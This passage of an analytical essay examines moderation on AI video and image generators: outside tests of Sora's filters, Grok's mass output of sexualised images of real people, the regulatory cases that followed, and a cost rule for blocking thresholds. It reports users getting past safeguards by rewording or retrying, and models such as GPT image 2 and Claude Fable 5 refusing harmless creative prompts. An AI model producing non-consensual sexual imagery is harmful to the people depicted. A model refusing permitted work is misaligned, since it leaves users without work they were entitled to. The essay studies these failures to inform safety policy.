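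The prompts also differed. OpenAI's testers deliberately wrote prompts to break its rules, and the company could adjust its checks for the kinds of failure they had thought of. An outside group may try something those testers hadn't considered. Outside groups also choose subjects where they expect the app to fail, and refusals are less newsworthy, so their success rates probably overstate how often the safeguards fail across all harmful requests.

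Some of the harm depended on what happened to a video after it was generated. A mock news broadcast can be satire when everyone watching knows it is invented, but can deceive people if it is reposted on another site. NewsGuard counted such videos as failures, while OpenAI's published results include no score for deception.

OpenAI's figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how the system handled obvious violations in those six categories, but they don't cover the areas where NewsGuard and Ekō found the most failures. This gap in coverage is a weaker explanation for the 404 Media clips, because visible violence against women clearly falls within a category that OpenAI tested.

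### Rules that changed after complaints

Some of the most visible problems on Sora came from OpenAI's rules, so no filter could have fixed them. OpenAI initially expected copyright owners to opt out if they didn't want their characters in Sora videos. In *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Already Melting Down Into Outrageous Drama*, Tangermann describes how users filled the app with SpongeBob, Pikachu and entire AI-made episodes of *South Park*. Within about a week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reversed the policy so that owners would have to opt in. He also promised them a share of future revenue.

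Eight days after the launch, 404 Media reported that Sora's new restrictions were blocking even some characters in the public domain, which anyone may use. One user called the app "literally unusable for anything even remotely creative." Copyright owners were also dissatisfied. According to Ortutay and O'Brien (2025), OpenAI was still responding in November to a trade group's complaint about videos made without permission, and said it was talking to studios and rights holders, including in Japan.

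Another gap involved dead celebrities. OpenAI blocked public figures but told PCMag that it allowed "historical figures". Users made realistic videos of Michael Jackson, Tupac Shakur and the painter Bob Ross. A video of Martin Luther King Jr. could pass every check because the rules permitted it. OpenAI restricted such videos after protests from family estates and an actors' union.

The launch rules already barred videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his cameo because he is alive, so his complaint was about enforcement. Public Citizen's letter to OpenAI cites an October 2025 CNBC report that the company tightened its guardrails on celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Cranston and the union SAG-AFTRA.

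Public pressure worked as an extra safeguard in all three cases and, unlike the other safeguards, it could change the rules. But it comes only after people have seen the videos, and it works best for those with lawyers or a large audience. A film studio can threaten to sue over one character, while a teenager who reports a cruel video her classmates made of her is unlikely to get OpenAI to change a default setting within a week.

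### Grok's public output

Grok is built into X (formerly Twitter) and also has its own app and website. Not everything on X is AI-generated, but xAI ran the software that made Grok's pictures, so it could have blocked them before release, as OpenAI could on Sora.

In late December 2025, Grok gained a feature for altering images and video. Users soon began posting photographs of real people, mostly women, and asking Grok to undress them. Grok posted the results in public replies, so outsiders could sample what it was producing, an advantage that none of the outside tests of Sora had.

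The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised and 101 as both sexualised and probably showing children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying those rates to all 4.6 million images gives about three million sexualised images, including roughly 23,000 that probably showed children.

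Sampling error hardly affects the first estimate, but the second is based on only 101 images, so the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 even if every label was correct. The researchers didn't examine the original photographs or the prompts and couldn't determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The three million may therefore include images of people who had consented and of people who don't exist.

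Other counts used different definitions and dates. The New York Times (2026) estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. Even by the lowest of these estimates, sexualised images were a large part of what people used the feature for.

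OpenAI had avoided much of this risk on Sora by refusing all uploaded images of realistic people at launch. That rule also blocked harmless requests, such as animating a family photograph. A prompt filter on Grok that checked the photograph and the instruction together could have refused requests to undress someone while allowing other edits.

### What X and xAI changed

X first relied on removing content and punishing users. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson said that the company removed illegal content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with law enforcement, and that people who prompted Grok to make illegal material would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. But the Center estimated that Grok was making about 190 sexualised images a minute. Just looking at each one for 30 seconds would have required 95 reviewers on duty at all times.

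Futurism (2026) reported that X limited the image-editing feature to paying users on 9 January, but that those users could still use it to undress people. X restricted the feature further on 14 January, two days after the UK regulator opened an investigation. The standalone Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in photographs. A block in the shared image generator would have covered X, the app and the website.

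Months later, in June, a WIRED investigation still found sexualised images and videos of famous women on Grok, including one of a member of Congress, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Users had got past the restrictions by describing what they wanted indirectly. Some of the material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it. The platform's own monitoring had again failed to remove it before a journalist enquired. Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reported that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

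The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the person had not consented. A classifier can't detect consent from a picture, but a prompt filter could have blocked these requests because the users had stated that there was none.

### Where the cases stand in December 2026

| Case | Latest step |
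|---|---|
| European Commission, under the Digital Services Act | Opened in January 2026, still undecided on 3 December |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Opened in January 2026, narrowed in October, no provisional findings at that point |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Preliminary findings reported in June 2026 |
| Oregon and Virginia | Lawsuits filed in November 2026 |
| New Mexico | Lawsuit reported on 1 December 2026 |

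The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, because the figure is an estimate based on 101 images that probably showed children.

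According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom is now concentrating on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. It made no findings on children's access to pornography, and set aside that part of the case after X fixed a fault in its age checks. If Ofcom decides that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

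Canada's commissioner provisionally found that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in safeguards from the start, and had seen no evidence that the new restrictions worked. Some governments acted faster by blocking Grok. Malaysia was one of them, and some of these bans ended after xAI added safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

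In their lawsuits, Oregon and Virginia allege that Musk's companies deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users and misled the public about its safety (Dupré, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, 2026). New Mexico has also sued Musk personally, alleging that Grok produced sexualised pictures of real New Mexico children and that employees' warnings had no effect (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). If the states prove these allegations, better classifiers alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because the company would also have had to be willing to use them.

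An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the first week of December. It applies to the tools, whereas the Commission's case concerns how X managed the risks of its service. Vergnolle doubts that a new law will achieve much if regulators don't enforce existing ones.

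## How strict should blocking be, and what can be left to later review?

After failures like those NewsGuard and Ekō found on Sora, a company can add another check or make its existing checks stricter. Either step should let fewer harmful clips through. But a new check usually helps less than its published accuracy suggests, and stricter checks also stop people from making clips that the rules allow.

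### Why a second check adds less than it seems to

In OpenAI's 2024 nudity test of the first Sora, the input checks missed 2.75% of the rule-breaking requests and the whole system missed 2.41%, so the output checks stopped only about an eighth of the rule-breaking requests that got past the input checks. If the output checks had been as good as the input checks and had made their mistakes independently, the two together would have missed 2.75% of 2.75%, which is less than 0.1%.

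The one-eighth figure is shaky because it rests on a difference of about one clip. OpenAI says the test had about 200 samples, but the percentages fit 291 better, with eight misses before the output checks and seven after.

Even in a large test, two checks would rarely be fully independent, because some violations are hard for any check to recognise. Suppose 10,000 clips break a rule. The violation is obvious in 9,500 of them, and each check misses 1% of these. The other 500 are subtle, and each check misses half. Each check therefore misses 345 clips, or 3.45%.

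Together, the two checks miss about 126 clips, almost all of them subtle, while two independent checks with the same error rate would miss about 12. Most of the clips that get past the first check are subtle (250 of the 345), so the second check does much worse on them than it does overall. A third check of the same kind would still miss about 63.

OpenAI found much less overlap when it tested its Images 2.0 generator. In standard mode, 27 of the 685 rule-breaking pictures got past both the prompt filter and the output check, compared with about 20 expected from two independent checks of the same accuracy. In thinking mode, 58 of 464 got past both, compared with 56 expected. The checks probably overlap less because the prompt filter examines the request, while the output check examines the finished picture.

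But the test counted only violations that OpenAI's automatic grader recognised. The company ran the grader ten times on each picture and used the consensus, which removes random mistakes but not mistakes the grader makes every time. If the grader and both checks fail to recognise a kind of harm, it doesn't appear in the results.

*CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tests whether safety filters miss images that are harmful only in a particular culture. (A gesture that is obscene in one country and friendly in another would be an example.) Across five open image generators, an average of 96.3% of the culture-specific prompts got past both the prompt filter and the image filter, compared with about 88% of the control prompts. The filters were weak on both groups, so these percentages don't carry over to a commercial system, but the difference between the groups is more useful. On one generator, adding the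 image filter cut the share of control prompts that got through from 92.1% to 83.6%, but the share of culture-specific prompts only from 98.9% to 94.4%. The paper's explanation is that a control prompt that gets past one filter often still contains an obvious cue that the other can catch.

Several classifiers in a row would probably have passed each of the clips of pregnant women on Sora, because the problem was clear only from the rest of the profile. A new check is likely to help most when it uses information that the earlier checks did not.

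A company can find out how much a later check contributes only by testing it on content that the earlier checks let through. Runway plans something close to this for its real-time models. According to McDowell, the company's manual testing will focus on borderline content that the input review is less likely to block.

### Why most blocked clips may be permitted ones

Suppose the users of a video app make a million clips a day, and 1% of the clips break a rule on violence. In OpenAI's test of Sora 2, the checks blocked 95.1% of violent and gory content and allowed 97% of benign content in the same category. At those rates, the checks would stop 9,510 of the 10,000 violations and let 490 through. They would also block 29,700 permitted clips, so only about 24% of the blocked clips would break the rule.

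If q is the share of clips that break the rule, r is recall and w is the share of permitted clips that the check wrongly blocks, then:

share of blocks that are correct = r × q / (r × q + w × (1 − q))

The result depends heavily on q, which the company can't control. The table keeps the Sora 2 rates and a million clips a day.

| Clips that break the rule | Violations that pass | Permitted clips blocked | Blocks that are correct |
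|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,900 | 27,000 | 78% |
| 1% | 490 | 29,700 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 49 | 29,970 | 3% |

The 3% false-block rate is probably too high for ordinary clips. At 0.3%, the app would block 2,970 permitted clips a day, and 76% of its blocks would be correct.

False blocks also fall unevenly, so someone making a war film may encounter them every day and someone making cooking videos may never encounter one. Even if they were spread evenly, with a 3% false-block rate, a user who made ten permitted clips would have a 26% chance of losing at least one. People could recheck every blocked clip, but at 30 seconds each, the 39,210 daily blocks in the main example would take 41 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

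A check can block mostly harmless clips without being too strict, if the violations it stops are serious enough. Blocking three harmless clips to stop one violation is justified if the violation is a threat against a real person, but not if it is a slightly bloody sword fight.

### A rule for choosing

A company that is unsure about a clip can compare the expected cost of blocking it with the expected cost of releasing it and relying on later review. Let p be the chance that the clip breaks a rule, B the cost of a false block, and H the harm that a violating clip would do if nobody ever removed it. Later review removes the clip after a share f of that harm has happened. Then:

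expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × B

expected cost of releasing = p × f × H

Blocking is better when the second cost is higher than the first, which gives the rule:

block at once if p / (1 − p) > B / (f × H)

Suppose a violation does 20 times as much harm as a false block. In the earlier example, a clip's views halve every 24 hours and the clip stays up for 48, so three-quarters of the harm happens before removal. The company should then block any clip with more than about a 6% chance of breaking the rule. If faster review cuts that share of the harm to a tenth, the threshold rises to 33%, so the company can block fewer permitted clips.

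Among the clips that only just meet the 6% threshold, the company accepts 15 false blocks for each violation it stops. The 24% in the million-clip example is an average over all blocked clips, including the obvious violations, so it can't be compared directly with this threshold. To apply the rule, a company needs to know how often clips just above its threshold turn out to be violations.

A classifier score of 0.06 doesn't necessarily mean that a clip has a 6% chance of breaking the rules. To estimate that chance, the company has to have people judge a sample of clips with similar scores and count the violations, then repeat this as users' habits change. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for outside developers, advises treating scores as signals for the developer's own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

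Later review also misses some violations. If it finds only a share d of them, f in the rule should become 1 − d × (1 − f). Suppose removing a violation prevents 90% of its harm, but reviewers and user reports find only half of the violations. The adjusted f is then 0.55, and the threshold falls from 33% to about 8%. Many of the reports described earlier produced no result, so a company that sets lenient thresholds because it promises quick takedowns needs evidence that the takedowns happen.

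### Leaving more to the output check

The same reasoning applies to a prompt filter, except that the later safeguards now include the output check. If the output check catches 87.3% of violations, as it did in the Images 2.0 test, 12.7% of them reach viewers. A value of 0.75 for f then falls to about 0.1, and the prompt filter's threshold rises from 6% to about 34%. A company with a good output check can therefore use a fairly lenient prompt filter for harms that the check can recognise, as long as it is willing to generate videos that it then throws away.

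OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 suggest that political and violent requests benefit most from not being refused outright. Sunburst turned 90.4% of the political test prompts and 83.1% of the violent ones into safe pictures, compared with about one in nine of the sexual ones. The remaining prompts led to blocked or unsafe pictures. Refusing every political prompt would therefore have lost more than nine safe pictures for each blocked or unsafe one.

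A company can also release a clip to its maker but keep it out of the feed until someone reviews it. Suppose this delay harms the maker of a permitted clip a tenth as much as a block would, and cuts f from 0.75 to 0.1. With H still at 20 times B, holding the clip back from the feed does the least expected harm when the chance of a violation is between about 0.8% and 31%. Below that range the company should release the clip normally, and above it the company should block the clip.

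This calculation leaves out reviewers' wages, but it suggests that many uncertain clips can be held back rather than blocked or fully released. Holding a clip back doesn't help if most of the harm comes from the maker having the file, because the maker already has it.

### Four kinds of content

The values in this table are invented to show how the rule behaves.

| Content | Harm compared with a false block | Share of harm done before removal | Block above |
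|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 10,000 times | 100% | 0.01% |
| Sexual fake of a real person | 200 times | 90% | 0.6% |
| Political satire that may deceive people | 10 times | 50% | 17% |
| Fictional violence | 2 times | 50% | 50% |

Child sexual abuse material does harm as soon as it is generated, because the person who asked for it may already have a copy. Later review can't undo that, so almost any suspicion justifies a block. OpenAI followed this logic with the first Sora when it refused to animate any photograph that its classifier flagged as showing a child. Runway says in its March 2026 usage policy that it applies a stricter standard to potentially harmful content whenever a child appears.

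If a company took the 0.01% threshold literally, it would have to refuse almost every video with a child in it, since no classifier can provide that much certainty. It can avoid this by applying the threshold only to requests that combine a child with anything sexual and allowing ordinary scenes such as birthday parties.

A low threshold for blocking doesn't justify a low threshold for punishment. If a clip has a 1% chance of being abuse material, the company should block it, but treating its maker as an offender would be wrong 99 times out of 100. When Runway becomes aware of abuse material, it reports it to NCMEC and suspends the account indefinitely. Those steps need much stronger evidence than blocking does, because a false accusation does far more harm than a lost clip.

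Sexual fakes of real adults should also be blocked early, mainly because removal is slow. The Instagram video that the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove had been up for about nine months. Runway avoids the question of consent by banning all adult nudity, which is simple to enforce but rules out life drawings. When a real person appeared in a Sora 2 clip, OpenAI used extra classifiers to look for non-consensual nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud.

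Political satire is harder to judge before release, because whether a clip breaks the rules often depends on how people use it. OpenAI gave the example of a protest scene, which can be part of a legitimate film or mislead people if somebody presents it as a current event. When the clip is created, the company can't know which will happen. That favours releasing the clip with a visible label and reviewing it if it starts to spread.

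Timing can reverse this. If a realistic fake of a candidate withdrawing appears the evening before an election, nearly all of the harm happens before anyone can review it. If f is 100% and the harm is 20 times as bad as a false block, the threshold falls to about 5%.

Platforms can be most lenient with fictional violence, because nobody is hurt and viewers usually know the scene is invented. With a 50% threshold, a platform blocks only clips that are more likely than not to break the rule.

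### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares B and H as if they had a common unit, but different people bear them. Blocking deprives a user of a clip, while releasing a harmful one may destroy the reputation of someone who has never opened the app. A company might reasonably give harm to outsiders more weight, because users chose the service and can leave it. Whoever sets H largely determines the outcome, and the formula can make that judgement look more objective than it is.

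It also assumes that a block prevents the harm. In NewsGuard's test, five of the nine false claims that Sora refused at first got through on a later attempt. If refusals generally worked no better than that, each one would prevent less than half the harm, and the 6% threshold would rise to about 13%. A user can also turn to another company's generator, in which case the first company's block may prevent little harm overall, although that company still avoids producing the clip itself.

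The rule applies to one clip at a time, so it can't detect uneven errors across groups of videos. An overall false-block rate of 3% could include a much higher rate for videos in one language or about one religion. The rule also leaves out legal duties. A US platform must report apparent child abuse material regardless of the burden.

### What strict blocking cost on Sora

Sora users noticed stricter blocking as soon as Sam Altman reversed the app's copyright policy on 4 October 2025. According to 404 Media, almost 300 people replied to one complaint on Reddit, and one of them said that Sora was flagging 90% of their requests. The site's reporter asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris and got a warning about similarity to third-party content, even though Dracula comes from an 1897 novel that anyone may adapt.

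People then used Sora to make videos protesting against the app. Popular clips showed Martin Luther King Jr. dreaming of a less strict app and the painter Bob Ross getting a copyright violation on his own canvas.

Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming?* reports that some users called the app practically useless because of the constant warnings, while others were already getting around the new controls. Both problems are common when a platform suddenly tightens its controls, because people who want to break the rules look for ways around them, while other users are surprised by a refusal and give up.

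The complaints don't give a false-block rate, because people who had no trouble had no reason to join the thread and some of the refused requests did infringe copyright. The episode concerned copyright, where much of the harm falls on companies that can sue, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI was too strict on violence or sexual content. It does show that a company can change its thresholds over a weekend and learn from user complaints what else it has blocked.

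### Runway's second thoughts about violence

Runway's March 2026 policy banned "graphic violence" and gore. It didn't mention sword fights or horror films, so people who wanted to make them had to guess whether they were allowed. On 12 November 2026, gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026) reported that Runway had updated its policy to allow more kinds of fictional violence, including sword fights, gunfights and horror. Runway kept its limits on graphic gore without context, non-consensual scenarios and the sexualisation of minors.

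Runway's update seems to respond to film-makers who found the moderation inconsistent or too strict. It is less clear how much the automated checks changed. The report describes a more explicit statement of what Runway accepts, which a company can publish without changing its blocking thresholds. A clear statement still helps, because a studio can't plan a film around a tool without knowing which scenes it will block.

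Users can now also tell Runway when it has wrongly blocked something or let through something it should have stopped. Runway's *How can I provide feedback if I think I'm receiving improper content* describes a feedback button on the error message for a blocked clip, so the option to report misses is probably newer. Both kinds of report help set thresholds. Complaints about blocks alone would push the company towards leniency, since people rarely complain that the system let them make something. But user reports don't measure either error rate, and the company needs random samples for that.

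False blocks at Runway can lose outside developers both money and access. Developers pay as many credits for a blocked video as for a successful one, and too many blocked requests lead to suspension, according to Runway's *Content Moderation System*. They can appeal a suspension. The charge makes some sense when Runway has already generated the video, but it means that developers pay for the classifier's mistakes.

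Other companies' users have had similar complaints. In July 2025, a user wrote on Adobe's forum that its generator had flagged a picture for a ketchup advert as gore, and that they had lost credits as a result. They had made the ketchup nearly orange so that nobody could mistake it for blood.

A company can reduce B by refunding credits, telling users which rule triggered the block, and not counting disputed blocks toward suspension. If these changes halved the harm from a false block, the threshold would fall from 6% to about 3%, and the company could justify blocking more videos.

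### The case for free expression

When a company removes a posted clip, the maker can show it to a reviewer or an appeal body and argue about what it means. A refused request leaves no clip to argue about, and the user may not know which part of the request caused the refusal. This is part of the reason US courts are especially suspicious of governments that block speech in advance. The legal limits on governments don't bind a private company, but a user who can't make a film because the company refused is in much the same position as someone whose speech a government blocked in advance.

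Broad rules also restrict serious work on difficult subjects. Runway's March policy banned content that "depicts, facilitates, or promotes" terrorism or self-harm. Read literally, that covers a drama about the victims of an attack, or a film about recovering from an eating disorder. *Moderation at the Crossroads*, a University of Chicago study of more than 1,000 Reddit posts about generative AI tools, found that users generally thought the tools blocked obviously malicious content effectively, but fiction writers complained about blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories. It also found that few companies explained how to appeal.

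Newer models still refuse harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools on designing interactive stories, reports that OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a language model, refused four harmless creative prompts because it misclassified them as requests about cyberattacks. Some refusals disappeared on another attempt or after rewording, which suggests that the systems weren't applying a fixed rule.

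OpenAI accepted part of this argument. Before releasing the first Sora, it studied more than 500,000 requests from over 300 early users and concluded that artists needed more flexibility on some sensitive subjects than ChatGPT would give them. It also wrote that preventing every form of content that is harmful only in context was neither "practical nor advisable".

OpenAI later took the opposite approach to historical figures. Graves (2025), in *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, quotes the company as recognising "strong free speech interests" in depicting such figures, while saying that public figures and their families should ultimately control how people use their likeness. This policy protects grieving families from cruel videos, but it could also let a politician's heirs block satire about the politician's record, even if every classifier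 worked correctly.

This argument is strongest when the harm depends on context and later review can still prevent most of it. It is a little weaker because someone who can't make a satirical video on Sora may be able to use another tool, but that matters much less if the leading companies all adopt similar rules.

### The case for child safety

If a platform waits for complaints before removing a video that harms a child, it acts only after the harm has begun. A complaint may never come, and if it does, people may already have saved copies. Nobody can then assure the child that every copy is gone. If the platform instead blocks a permitted clip by mistake, the user can usually make another.

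At this scale, even a highly accurate system can let abusive videos through. If an app received a million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 sought abusive material, there would be 3,650 such requests a year. A system that stopped 99% of them would still produce about 37 abusive videos.

Many people would go further and say that it is wrong to weigh a child's abuse against other people's entertainment at all. That objection rules out accepting a few abusive videos in exchange for a more popular app. But it also means that H has no finite value, so the threshold is zero and the company couldn't release any video, because no check is perfect. Even the strictest operating platform accepts some risk, and it should say how much.

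The argument for a low blocking threshold is much weaker for content that has little to do with children. The threshold for abuse material is low because the harm is extreme and irreversible from the moment of creation, which isn't true of most other categories. A fight between two adult knights, for example, doesn't create a victim, and a platform can keep it away from teenagers without refusing to make it.

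The two arguments do conflict over some serious films. A director might want to make a drama about a teenager who reports an abusive coach, with nothing sexual on screen. A strict prompt filter may refuse the request because it mentions abuse and a child, but a lenient one would also let through people who use the same description as a pretext. Human reviewers could tell many of these requests apart before release, and such cases are probably rare enough for a company to afford the review. The director would currently have few options on Runway. Its *Why is my input getting content moderated?* says that the support team can't switch off moderation for any account, project or topic, whatever the user intends.
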